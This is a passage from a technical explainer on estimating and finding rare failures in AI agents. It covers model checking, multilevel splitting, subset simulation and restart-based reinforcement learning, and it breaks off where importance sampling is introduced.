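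The sudden losses don't show that the failures are shallow, because a deep failure can also produce a sudden loss. In the combination lock, suppose that opening the lock is the failure, which has a depth of six. An agent that has made five correct choices still has a 90% chance of avoiding it, so nearly all of the loss comes at the last step.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replaced individual steps in 1,299 failed runs and turned 555 of them, or 43%, into successes. Those failures could still have had several preconditions, because changing any one of the lock's six choices also keeps it closed. The number of different steps that would each fix the run on their own is a better clue to the number of preconditions. The lock has six such steps, while Bonagiri and colleagues found only one or two in most of the repaired runs. That suggests these failures had few preconditions,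 but they tried only three replacements per step, and in three of the four benchmarks they predicted the outcome instead of rerunning the task. Some preconditions may also lie in the task or the environment, where replacing the agent's steps would not reveal them.

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, propose a different measure, the smallest set of steps that someone would have to correct for the run to succeed. The size of this set can differ from a failure's depth. If an agent makes three mistakes and each would ruin the run by itself, the set has three steps, but each failure has a depth of one.

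All of these studies examined failures common enough to collect by running agents normally. Shen and colleagues, for example, chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Rare failures may be rare because they require many preconditions. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the software that surrounds language models in agents and reported that existing tests would miss many of those failures. Developers' tests fully covered only 14 of the 98 conditions that control how the agent's work proceeds, and left 62 untested.

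Progress towards a failure is also hard to see in agents' transcripts. Shen and colleagues asked four leading AI models to find the first mistake in each failed run, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest loss. Repeatedly restarting runs can reveal the losses, but this took an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

The idea of depth doesn't fit some failures. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and no particular set of errors was responsible. Counting preconditions would make this failure look very deep, although an agent can reach it by making many ordinary mistakes.

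Agents also behave randomly, so testing a combination once is not enough. Suppose that a tester can insert 20 kinds of event into a run, and that the three events in the password example cause a leak 10% of the time when they occur in the right order. A sequence covering array of 22 runs includes all 6,840 ordered triples of events. To have a 95% chance of seeing the leak, the tester needs to use the whole array 29 times, which takes 638 runs. If the three events occur in that order in only one ordinary run in 1,000, random sampling would need about 30,000 runs for the same chance.

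At $168 a run, the price of the most expensive test described earlier, the 638 runs would cost about $107,000 instead of $5 million. But they would find the leak only if the tester's 20 events include the right three, and if the agent still reaches the later events after the earlier ones have changed its behaviour. The runs also wouldn't show how often the leak happens in normal use.

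## How did model checking cope with too many states?

Covering arrays test a well-chosen sample of a system's possible behaviours. *Model checking* examines all of them, but in a formal model of the system. Engineers use model checking on computer chips, communication protocols and programs with several threads.

A model checker needs a list of the system's possible states, its starting states, the transitions between states, and a property such as "the two traffic lights are never green at the same time". It begins at the starting states, follows every transition, and records each state it reaches so it never explores one twice. If it reaches a state in which both lights are green, it returns the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the property holds in every run of the model, however long. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph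 Sifakis founded the field in 1981 and gave the lecture *Model Checking* when they received the Turing Award for it.

Exploring states takes much less computation than exploring trajectories when many trajectories pass through the same states. With 10 continuations per step, there are $10^{20}$ trajectories of 20 steps, but if they all move among the same 1,000 states, the checker needs to follow only 10,000 transitions.

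The number of states can also grow exponentially, but with the number of components instead of the number of steps. A system's state consists of the state of every component, so $n$ components with $k$ states each have up to $k^n$ combinations. A chip with 100 one-bit memory cells has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Some combinations may be unreachable, but usually far too many remain to list, a problem called the *state-space explosion*. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) put the limit for checkers that stored states one by one at about $10^8$ states.

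### Describing many states at once

A huge set of states can have a short description. For example, "the first bit is 1" describes half of the chip's $2^{100}$ states. *Symbolic* model checking uses such descriptions instead of listing the states one by one.

Burch and colleagues stored each description as a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and merges any parts that would continue identically. The condition "$a$ and $b$, or $c$ and $d$" takes four tests, while a full table has 16 rows. With 20 such pairs, the diagram has 40 tests and the table has about a trillion rows. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. A diagram that tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members needs about two million tests instead of 40.

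The checker also stores the transitions as a diagram, so it can calculate the successors of a whole set of states in one operation. It starts with the initial states, adds their successors, and repeats until the set stops growing.

Burch and colleagues tested this on simple processor circuits. The largest had about $1.5 \times 10^{29}$ reachable states. A smaller one, with 8-bit registers and a single logical operation, needed a diagram of 42,000 nodes and took 22 minutes to verify on a workstation of the time. The diagrams grew only linearly with the number of bits per register, because the circuits passed a fixed amount of information from each bit position to the next. Multiplication lacks this regularity, so its diagrams quickly become unmanageable. Later refinements could handle more than $10^{120}$ states, but still could not handle many large industrial designs.

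### Skipping equivalent runs

*Partial-order reduction* exploits actions that don't affect each other. Two actions are *independent* if neither can make the other possible or impossible, and doing them in either order leads to the same state. The checker needs to try independent actions in only one order.

Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software*, give an example in which several threads store messages in a shared table. One thread writes the number 12 in slot 84, and another writes 13 in slot 91. The table ends up the same whichever goes first. In the full test, each thread stores four messages, so 11 threads make 44 writes. Even with each thread's own writes in a fixed order, there are

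$$\frac{44!}{(4!)^{11}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{39}$$

possible orders. No two of these writes use the same slot, so all the orders are equivalent, and the checker explored just one. With a twelfth thread, some messages compete for a slot and the order starts to matter.

Earlier methods predicted conflicts between threads from the program's code. When the code didn't show which memory locations the threads would use, these methods treated every pair of writes as a possible conflict and ruled out almost no runs. Flanagan and Godefroid's checker runs the program once, records what each thread accessed, and goes back only to points where reversing two conflicting operations could change the result. If all runs are finite, it still finds every deadlock and every violated assertion.

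*Symmetry reduction* exploits interchangeable components. Ten identical servers with four states each have $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. If it makes no difference which server is in which state, the checker only has to track how many are in each, which leaves 286 cases. The saving can't exceed a factor of $n!$ for $n$ components, and it disappears if the components behave differently.

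### Leaving out detail

*Abstraction* groups states that differ only in details that probably don't matter. A checker might record whether a queue is empty but ignore what is in it. The abstract model allows a move from one group to another if at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second. Every real run therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if no abstract run fails, no real run does either.

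The abstract model may also contain runs that the real system doesn't, which can cause false alarms. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) introduced an automatic way to deal with them. When the checker finds a counterexample in the abstract model, it looks for a matching run in the detailed model. If there is none, it splits the group of states responsible for the false alarm and tries again. This adds detail only where the property requires it. One test case was a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory cells, which allow up to $3 \times 10^{150}$ states.

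### Turning the search into a logic puzzle

A different approach is to write the question "can the system fail within $T$ steps?" as one large logical formula. Let $I(s)$ mean that $s$ is a starting state, $R(s,s')$ that $s'$ can follow $s$, and $B(s)$ that $s$ is a failure. The formula is

$$I(s_0) \wedge R(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge R(s_{T-1},s_T) \wedge \big(B(s_0) \vee \dots \vee B(s_T)\big),$$

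where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for a solution. Any solution spells out a counterexample step by step. If there is no solution, no run fails within $T$ steps. This is *bounded model checking*, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed as a way to avoid the memory problems of decision diagrams.

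The formula's length grows only linearly with $T$, although the number of trajectories grows exponentially. The solver may still take exponential time in the worst case, but a single deduction can often rule out a vast number of trajectories. The main weakness is that an ordinary bounded check covers only the first $T$ steps.

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced IC3, an algorithm that can prove a property for runs of any length while checking only one step at a time. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0, adds 2 at each step and wraps around after 7. To prove that the counter never reaches 7, IC3 has to rule out 5, the only number that leads to 7. It could rule out 5, 3 and 1 one at a time, but it searches for a simpler condition that excludes many states together. The condition "the last binary digit is 0" excludes all the odd numbers. It is true at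 the start, and adding 2 can't make it false, so the counter never reaches 7.

Proofs for real systems need hundreds or thousands of such conditions. In one benchmark, IC3 worked through 753,335 one-step questions in 178 seconds and produced a proof with 1,723 conditions. It came third in a 2010 competition for hardware model checkers, leaving 105 problems unsolved. The method works best when short conditions each rule out many states.

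### Sampling when the model is too large

*Statistical model checking* tests a sample of runs instead of exhaustively exploring the model. The method in Younes and Simmons's *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* needs only a way to generate runs. It checks the property on each run and uses a sequential test to decide after each one whether to stop. *Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual for PRISM, a model checker that handles systems with random behavior, recommends sampling for models too large to check in the normal way.

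Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's failure probability $\mu$ is above or below one in 1,000. If it is extremely close to that threshold, the test could take an enormous number of runs, so the tester chooses a margin. With a margin of 0.0005, the test has to distinguish $\mu \le 0.0005$ from $\mu \ge 0.0015$, and either answer is acceptable in between. After $n$ runs with $f$ failures, the tester calculates how much more likely these results are under the higher probability than under the lower one:

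$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.0015}{0.0005}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{0.9985}{0.9995}\right)^{n-f}.$$

Each failure triples $\Lambda$, and each clean run reduces it by about 0.1%. To keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the agent at about 5% each, the tester stops and rejects the agent when $\Lambda$ reaches 19, or stops and accepts it when $\Lambda$ falls to 1/19.

An agent that never fails passes after about 2,900 runs. The test rejects an agent that fails three times in the first 350 runs. On average, the test takes about 5,900 runs if $\mu$ is 0.0005 and 4,100 if it is 0.0015, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 10,500. As with Hoeffding's bound, the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of possible states or trajectories.

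The guarantee is much weaker than an exhaustive checker's. It limits the chance of a wrong verdict, but an agent that fails once in 3,000 runs will usually pass, and the test doesn't prove that any particular failure is impossible. The tester also must be able to generate new runs. *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* points out that a tester with only a fixed set of logs can still draw conclusions, but can't fully control the chance of error.

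Younes and Simmons also allow for mistakes in scoring individual runs. They needed this for properties that contain probabilities, but the same mathematics applies when an AI judge scores an agent's runs. For rare failures, the judge has to be extremely accurate. In the example above, the test can't separate the two cases if the judge might wrongly flag as many as one clean run in 1,000, because false alarms alone could account for the difference. Testers can remove false alarms by having people check every flagged run, but this doesn't find failures the judge missed.

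### Attempts on language models and agents

To apply an exhaustive checker to a language model, one must define the model's state. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats text generation as a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. This fits because the state can include all the text so far, but then two different texts are always different states, even if they mean the same thing. Runs that have diverged never rejoin, so the checker loses the main advantage of exploring states instead of trajectories.

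Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, built such a tree for several small models. In one test, they gave Mistral-7B the opening "The player won because" and followed its likely continuations for five tokens. At each step, their program kept the most likely tokens until they held 80% of the probability, up to 15 tokens, and merged the others into a single dead end. It also reduced each text to a whole number showing whether it leaned towards male or female terms. The tree had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The calculated chance of a male-leaning text was 3.65%.

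This figure is exact only for the reduced tree. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps could leave as little as 33% by the end, or less if 15 tokens don't add up to 80%. The true chance is therefore at least 3.65% and could be much higher. In a smaller comparison with Gemma-2B, reducing the maximum number of tokens from 32,000 to 9 cut a two-token tree from 9,637 states to 499, but also lowered the calculated chance of male-leaning text from 0.5% to 0.4%. Such pruning is especially risky when checking for rare failures, which may depend on the unlikely tokens that the checker discards.

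Ordinary sampling would also have taken less computation. Estimating a probability of 3.65% to within 10% of its value takes about 2,600 samples, or 13,000 tokens at five tokens each, and sampling doesn't require leaving any tokens out. Exhaustive checking might be worthwhile if it could find much rarer outcomes, but that would require keeping far more of the tree.

For agents, researchers usually check the software around the language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models whose states record the agent's task, memory and tool calls, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Some of these models assume that the language model could choose any available action, so a property that holds in them holds however badly the language model behaves.

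*Agentproof* (2026) applies this idea to workflows, which are graphs of the stages an agent can go through. It extracts the graph automatically from four popular agent frameworks and checks, for example, whether the agent can reach a destructive tool or whether a person must always approve something between two sensitive actions. On 18 workflows, it often found dead ends and missing approval steps, and it checked graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. It is this fast because each node represents a stage of the workflow and leaves out what the agent has read or written. *Agentproof* doesn't verify the content of the language model's output, such as whether it is true.

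*Lean4Agent* (2026), which aims to verify both workflows and individual trajectories, questions the value of purely structural checks, arguing that advanced language models seldom make structural mistakes and that a well-formed workflow can still do the wrong thing. It is hard to dispute that a well-formed workflow can fail, but the rarity of models' structural mistakes is a weaker objection to *Agentproof*, because the developer may be the one who left out an approval step, and a reliable model won't necessarily compensate for that.

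### Which remedies carry over to agents?

Decision diagrams, bounded model checking and IC3 all need the system's transitions written as a formula that a computer can manipulate. In principle such a formula exists for a language model, because a computer calculates its output probabilities with finite precision. But a model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, and the decision diagram for multiplying just two large numbers is already too large to build. The websites and programs that an agent uses add more code, much of which the tester can't see. These three methods can therefore check an agent's permission system or workflow, but not the whole agent.

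Bounding the horizon can also be applied to AI agents, and in one respect it suits them better than circuits. A circuit can keep running past the bound, but the software around an agent can stop it after 50 steps, so a guarantee for 50 steps would cover the whole run. That guarantee is still hard to get, because without a solver the tester has to check $b^{50}$ trajectories.

Merging equivalent orders works for tools but often not for the language model. Whether an agent reads its calendar or its inbox first makes no difference to either, but it changes the transcript, which the language model reads before choosing its next action. The two orders therefore lead to different states and may lead to different behaviour. Even small differences in wording caused Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents to follow different trajectories. A developer can remove the ordering difference by having the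 agent request both items in one step and always presenting the results in the same order.

Partial-order reduction is more promising for teams of agents with separate transcripts, because such agents resemble threads. Three agents that each take 10 actions can interleave them in $5.6 \times 10^{12}$ orders. If the agents use different files and exchange no messages, all of these orders are equivalent for any given choice of actions. A tester would need to vary the order only around shared files and messages. This reduces the number of orders to test but not the number of things each agent might do, and it fails if the agents can notice the order indirectly, for example through timestamps.

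Assuming symmetry is also risky. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their opening with similar words, "athlete" and "champ" produced male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock". Swapping two customers' names, which makes no difference to a database, could change what a language model does.

Abstraction is the most useful idea for agents, as long as the tester understands what it can prove. For the earlier password leak, a tester could reduce each transcript to three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has read the configuration file, whether an upload has failed, and whether the agent has been asked to post its log publicly. That gives only eight states. If the model allows every action that the agent's tools permit, a checker will immediately find a path to the leak. But it would find the same path for a careful agent and a careless one, because the model doesn't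 include how likely the agent is to take each action.

In counterexample-guided refinement, the checker would now look for a matching run in the detailed model. Someone testing an agent has no such model, so they have to run the agent in that situation. If the agent leaks the password, the counterexample is real. If it doesn't leak it in 3,000 runs, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that it leaks less than once in 1,000 runs under those conditions, so the tester can't safely delete the path. Estimating the transitions from logs has the same problem, because a transition that never appears in the logs may just be rare.

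The tester can delete the path from the eight-state model if software blocks it, for example by refusing all public posts once the agent has opened the configuration file. A checker can then prove that the agent never posts publicly after opening that file, whatever the language model does. The proof covers only the facts that the eight-state model tracks. If the agent can get the same password from another file, which the model doesn't track, the password could still leak.

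## When does restarting from intermediate states make rare failures cheaper to find?

A tester who can't prove that a failure is impossible can instead run the agent, but not every run has to start from the beginning. The tester can save a *snapshot*, a copy of everything needed to resume a run from a given step, and let the agent continue from it many times. Skipping the early steps reduces the computation needed by a fixed factor. People often confuse this with the saving from restarting at states closer to the failure, which can be far larger because the computation needed then grows more slowly as failures become rarer.

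### Sharing the early steps

Suppose a tester runs an agent through a fraction $f$ of a full run, saves a snapshot, and finishes the run $k$ times. If every step costs the same, the total is $f + k(1-f)$ full runs instead of $k$. With many copies, the saving approaches a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Branching after step 80 of a 100-step run therefore reduces the number of steps by at most a factor of 5. It saves less money if most of the cost comes from rereading the history, because later steps have more history to reread. The first 80 steps then account for only about 64% of the cost, so branching reduces the cost by at most a factor of 2.8.

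These factors don't depend on how rare the failure is. The copies also show only what happens after one particular prefix, so if the agent can't reach the failure from there, running more copies won't reveal it.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

*Splitting* restarts several copies of a run from each promising intermediate state and tracks the probability of reaching that state. It dates from 1951, when Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris used it to study particles passing through matter. Few simulated particles get through a thick radiation shield, so physicists copy the ones that get partway.

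For an agent, consider a failure with six preconditions, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of occurring once the previous ones have occurred. The failure probability is the product of these conditional probabilities:

$$\mu = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6 = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^6 = 10^{-6}.$$

The tester estimates each factor separately. Out of 5,400 runs from the start, about 540 will meet the first precondition, and the tester saves a snapshot of each at that moment. Restarting ten copies from each snapshot gives another 5,400 attempts, of which about 540 will meet the second precondition, and so on. Multiplying the six observed fractions gives an estimate of the failure's probability. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) shows that this estimate is correct on average, even though each stage starts from states that the previous stage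 happened to reach.

The number 5,400 comes from the earlier formula for the relative error. Its square is $(1-p)/(np)$ for each stage, or $9/n$ when $p = 1/10$. When the factors are independent, their squared relative errors approximately add up, so with $m$ stages

$$r^2 \approx \frac{m(1-p)}{np}.$$

For six stages, $r^2 = 54/n$. A 10% error requires $r^2 = 0.01$, so $n = 5{,}400$ and the six stages take 32,400 partial runs. Monte Carlo sampling, which starts every run from the beginning and counts failures, needs $1/(\mu r^2)$ complete runs, or 100 million, for the same error.

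| Failure probability | Monte Carlo runs | Partial runs with ideal splitting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 100,000 | 8,100 | 12 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 32,400 | 3,100 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion | 72,900 | 1.4 million |

Monte Carlo needs ten times as many attempts for each additional precondition, while the attempts needed for ideal splitting grow only with the square of the number of preconditions. Finding a single failure takes even fewer attempts, about 60, as with the combination lock.

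The figure of 32,400 depends on several assumptions:

- Every failing run passes through all six stages, and the tester can recognize each one when it happens.
- Each stage has a success probability of one in ten.
- All the states saved at a stage have the same chance of reaching the next one, so the stages behave like independent experiments.
- A restarted run behaves exactly as the original could have, but with new random choices.

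L'Ecuyer and colleagues call this setting oversimplified and use it only to show the possible size of the saving. Partial runs may also be long, because the nine in ten that don't reach the next stage may have to continue to the end before the tester can rule it out. Even if every partial run cost as much as a full one, the total would be about $5,500 at GPT-5.5's price of $0.17 per run, compared with $17 million for Monte Carlo. At $168 per run, it would be $5.4 million instead of $16.8 billion.

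### Choosing the levels and the number of copies

For most systems, testers have no list of the failure's preconditions, so they use a *progress score*, a number computed partway through a run to estimate how close the run is to the failure. They then choose increasing thresholds for the score, called *levels*, and start new runs from the states where earlier runs crossed them.

The levels don't need to be spaced precisely. L'Ecuyer and colleagues calculate that the method is most efficient when the chance of getting from one level to the next is about $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. For a one-in-a-million failure, six levels with a chance of one in ten each would take 32,400 partial runs, and 20 levels with a chance of about one in two would take 40,000. Three levels with a chance of one in 100 would take 89,100.

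The number of copies matters more. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next level, making ten copies of each successful run keeps the total steady. Twenty copies would double the total at every level, so the sixth stage would have 32 times as many runs as the first. With five copies, the sixth stage would have only 1/32 as many, and most of the benefit would disappear. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) tested the effect of such mistakes on a simulated queueing network with a failure probability of about $5 \times 10^{-30}$. With the right number of copies, the estimate had an error of 12%. With 38% too many copies, the error rose to 258%, and with 24% too few, the estimate was a quarter of the true value.

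Testers rarely know the right number in advance, so it is more robust to fix the total number of attempts at each level and divide them among the runs that reached it. But the tester then has to store all the snapshots from a level before restarting any of them.

### Letting the runs set the levels

*Subset simulation* chooses the levels automatically. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) to estimate how likely buildings are to fail in earthquakes. The tester simulates, say, 1,000 random earthquakes and ranks them by how far the building sways. The first level is the minimum sway among the top 10%. The method then generates new earthquakes that reach this level, uses the top 10% of those to set the next level, and continues until at least 10% of a batch are failures. If this takes $L$ levels,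 the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^L$ times the fraction of failures in the last batch.

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, demonstrates subset simulation on a simple mathematical example with a failure probability of $10^{-10}$. With 9,100 samples, the method estimated the probability at $1.58 \times 10^{-10}$. Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have found no failures and estimated zero.

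Subset simulation creates new samples by slightly altering the inputs of earlier ones and keeping the changes that stay above the current level. It doesn't resume a simulation partway through. For an agent, whose later inputs depend on its earlier actions, restarting is more natural. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* works this way, as Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, describe:

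1. Start $N$ runs and record the highest progress score that each one reaches.
2. Discard the run with the lowest maximum.
3. Pick another run at random, copy it up to the point where it first passed the discarded run's maximum, and continue the copy with new random choices.
4. Repeat until all $N$ runs have reached the failure.

Each replacement removes a fraction $1/N$ of the $N$ runs, so after $J$ replacements the estimated failure probability is $(1-1/N)^J$. If the true failure probability is $\mu$, the expected number of replacements is about $N \ln(1/\mu)$. With 100 runs and a one-in-a-million failure, that is roughly 1,400 replacements.

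The theory assumes that scores change smoothly and never tie. If an agent's score just counts how many of three preconditions it has met, many runs will tie and there may be no clear top 10%. The tester would then do better to use the three counts as fixed levels.

Adaptive methods can still require too many simulations. In *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied systems that take a lot of computation to simulate and concluded that splitting can't be applied directly when the number of simulations is severely limited.

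### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting needs a score that contains information about the failure. If the score is noise, the top 10% of runs are no closer to the failure than the rest, and selecting them six times achieves nothing. Many failures have no obvious score. Yang and colleagues give the example of a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. A tester can check whether a finished run contains that combination, but every run without it gets the same score of zero.

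Copies may also be too alike. The agent in the first section takes its most likely action 91% of the time, so if only five steps remain after a restart, 62% of the copies will take the same five actions. Copies also share their history. In the ideal example, the final stage produces about 540 failures, but these descend from only about 155 of the 540 runs that passed the first stage. This does little harm when all saved states are equally likely to lead to failure, but if they differ, a few early runs can dominate the estimate by chance.

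The most deceptive problem occurs when most runs that cross a level are of a kind that will never reach the failure. Glasserman and colleagues showed this with customers who wait in one queue and then another. The failure was the second queue reaching a given length before the system emptied, and the progress score was that queue's current length.

This score worked well when the second queue was the bottleneck. When the first queue was the bottleneck, the estimates got worse as the failure became rarer:

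| Length that counts as a failure | True probability | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3.82 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.85 \times 10^{-6}$ | ±3.9% |
| 60 | $3.47 \times 10^{-18}$ | $9.61 \times 10^{-19}$ | ±73% |
| 100 | $3.16 \times 10^{-30}$ | $7.85 \times 10^{-32}$ | ±188% |

The last estimate is 40 times too low, and even the top of its reported range is 14 times too low. In this system, the second queue usually becomes very long only after many customers have built up in the first queue and then move to the second. But most runs that reach the early levels have few customers in the first queue, so splitting made many copies of runs that were unlikely to get much further.

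A tester who checked the method on the shortest queue would have found it accurate to within 1%. Most repetitions of the experiment give an estimate that is too low, which makes a system look safer than it is. The method is still correct on average, because an occasional repetition would give an estimate high enough to make up for the low ones.

The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose a tester scores runs by how many warnings the agent has ignored, but the failure also requires administrator access, which the agent can get only at the start. If 1,000 runs yield 100 snapshots at the first level, and one in 1,000 such states has administrator access, there is a 90% chance that none of the snapshots has it, in which case the failure will not appear however many times the tester copies them.

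*A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman et al., 1998) showed that the levels have to follow the most likely path to the failure, and that even then splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency. *On efficiency of multilevel splitting* describes a scheme that reaches the best possible efficiency, but designing it requires a mathematical analysis of how the failure is most likely to happen. Such an analysis is possible for queues with known arrival rates, but nobody can do it for a language model working on a computer.

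### The ideal progress score

The best score for a prefix is the probability that a run continuing from it will end in the failure. Mathematicians and chemists call this the *committor function*. With this score, all states at a given level have the same chance of failing, so it doesn't matter which of them a run reaches. In the queueing example, this score would have taken both queues into account.

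Cérou and colleagues calculated how much the score affects the accuracy of adaptive multilevel splitting when the number of initial runs, $N$, is large. With the ideal score, the squared relative error is $\ln(1/\mu)/N$, where $\mu$ is the failure probability. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a 10% relative error then takes about 1,400 initial runs and 19,000 restarts. With the worst possible score, the variance can be up to twice that of Monte Carlo sampling with $N$ runs, so the tester could run all the restarts and still get a less accurate estimate than Monte Carlo sampling would give without them.

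Unfortunately, computing the ideal score is at least as hard as the original problem. If $g(x)$ is the score of a prefix $x$, then

$$g(x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, g(xu),$$

where $u$ ranges over the possible next steps and $xu$ is the prefix extended by $u$. A finished run scores 1 if it contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. Working out $g(x)$ exactly means adding up all possible continuations. Before the first step, $g$ is simply $\mu$, the number the tester wanted to know. As L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out, anyone who knew the score of every state would have no need for simulation.

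Training a model to predict the score has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues note that the training data would contain only about one failure per $1/\mu$ ordinary runs, so a tester with enough failures to train the model could usually have estimated $\mu$ directly.

An approximate score can still be very useful, because splitting only requires it to rank states in roughly the right order. If the levels are fixed in advance, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested splitting on a version of the two-queue system in which the second queue was the bottleneck and the failure probability was $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$. A score based on how many more arrivals and transfers were needed to reach failure reduced the variance by a factor of about 10 million, for the same number of runs at each level.

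Testers can also improve a score between rounds of runs. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a method from nuclear physics that divides the possible states into regions, measures what fraction of the runs entering each region reach the target, and uses these fractions as the score in the next round. For the password leak, the regions could be the eight combinations of its three preconditions. This works only if the early rounds sometimes reach the failure, so the tester still needs a reasonable first guess at the score.

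### What restarts can do in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers study restarts as a way to find strategies that earn high rewards. A tester can apply their results by treating the failure as the reward and looking for a strategy that makes it likely. The strategy might determine what the user's messages say or when a tool returns an error.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes an algorithm that uses a simulator able to generate a random next state from any state and action. The algorithm tries every available action several times from the current state, does the same from each resulting state, and continues to a chosen depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the random outcomes and picking the best action at each point. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how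 many states exist, even if there are infinitely many, because a small sample of outcomes is enough to estimate an average.

The number of simulated steps that sparse sampling needs doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten actions and ten samples of each, looking one step ahead takes 100 simulated steps, two steps ahead takes about 10,000, and 20 steps ahead takes about $10^{40}$, which is too many to run.

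Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues built Go-Explore for video games with rewards that are hard to reach (*First return, then explore*, 2020). It searches much further by keeping an archive of the states it has visited. It picks a promising state from the archive, restores it, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new kinds of state it finds. States count as the same kind if they look similar, for example when shrunken images of the screen match. If this grouping is too fine, the archive fills up with near-duplicates, and if it is too coarse, new discoveries look like old ones and the search stops making progress.

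In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on what Go-Explore found scored 43,791 on average, nearly four times the previous record of 11,618. In Pitfall, they scored 6,954, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same rules. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. A standard learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames. Another algorithm, which got a bonus for reaching new kinds of state but couldn't restore old ones, also failed in a billion frames, while Go-Explore succeeded with a fiftieth as many.

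Go-Explore is useful to testers mainly because it can find a failure without a score that points towards it, as long as the grouping of states captures the differences that matter. It doesn't estimate how often the failure occurs, because it picks promising states without tracking the probability of reaching them. It may also take random actions that the agent under test would almost never take. To find failures that the agent could plausibly cause, the tester would have to let the agent choose its own actions after each restart.

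Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the ability to return to any state already visited can make some hard learning problems tractable. One of their algorithms finds a nearly optimal strategy in a number of runs that grows only polynomially, under two conditions:

- *Coverability*: there is a single mix of situations that represents all strategies reasonably well. More precisely, no strategy encounters any combination of state and action more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the mix, and the number of runs grows with $C$.
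- *Realizability*: the learner starts with a set of candidate functions, one of which correctly gives the best reward achievable after each action in each state. The learner doesn't need to know which one it is.

Restarts help because the learner can return to a state, repeat the same action many times, average the outcomes, and check each candidate function against the results. Without restarts, the known algorithms need stronger assumptions about the candidates. In the locks that Li studied, by contrast, the learner could restart from good states but couldn't tell which states were good.

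Realizability is demanding for someone testing an agent, because the set of candidate functions must include the correct one. When the failure counts as the reward, the correct function is close to the ideal progress score, except that it assumes the strategy makes the best choices from then on. The algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues offer a more efficient one, but it requires a stricter form of coverability and further assumptions about the candidate functions.

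The guarantee also weakens as the reward gets smaller. The number of runs grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the strategy's expected reward may fall short of the best possible. If some sequence of messages makes the agent fail half the time, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is enough to find one that works nearly as well. If even the best sequence causes a failure only once in a million runs, $\varepsilon$ has to be below one in a million, and the guarantee may require at least as many runs as Monte Carlo sampling.

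## How well do rare-event methods work on language models?

Splitting restarts the unchanged agent from promising states, whereas *importance sampling* draws samples from an altered model in which the failure is common, then reweights the results to estimate the failure's true probability. Researchers have recently tried both methods on language models and report savings ranging from a factor of 10 to a factor of several thousand. The largest savings come from very short outputs and from failures that the tester can anticipate.

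### Reweighting samples from an altered model

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under test produces the output $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the altered model's probability of producing it. Let $\Phi(y)$ be 1 if the output contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is then

$$\mu = \sum_y p(y)\,\Phi(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\Phi(y).$$

The second sum is an average over the altered model's outputs, so the tester can draw $n$ outputs from that model and calculate

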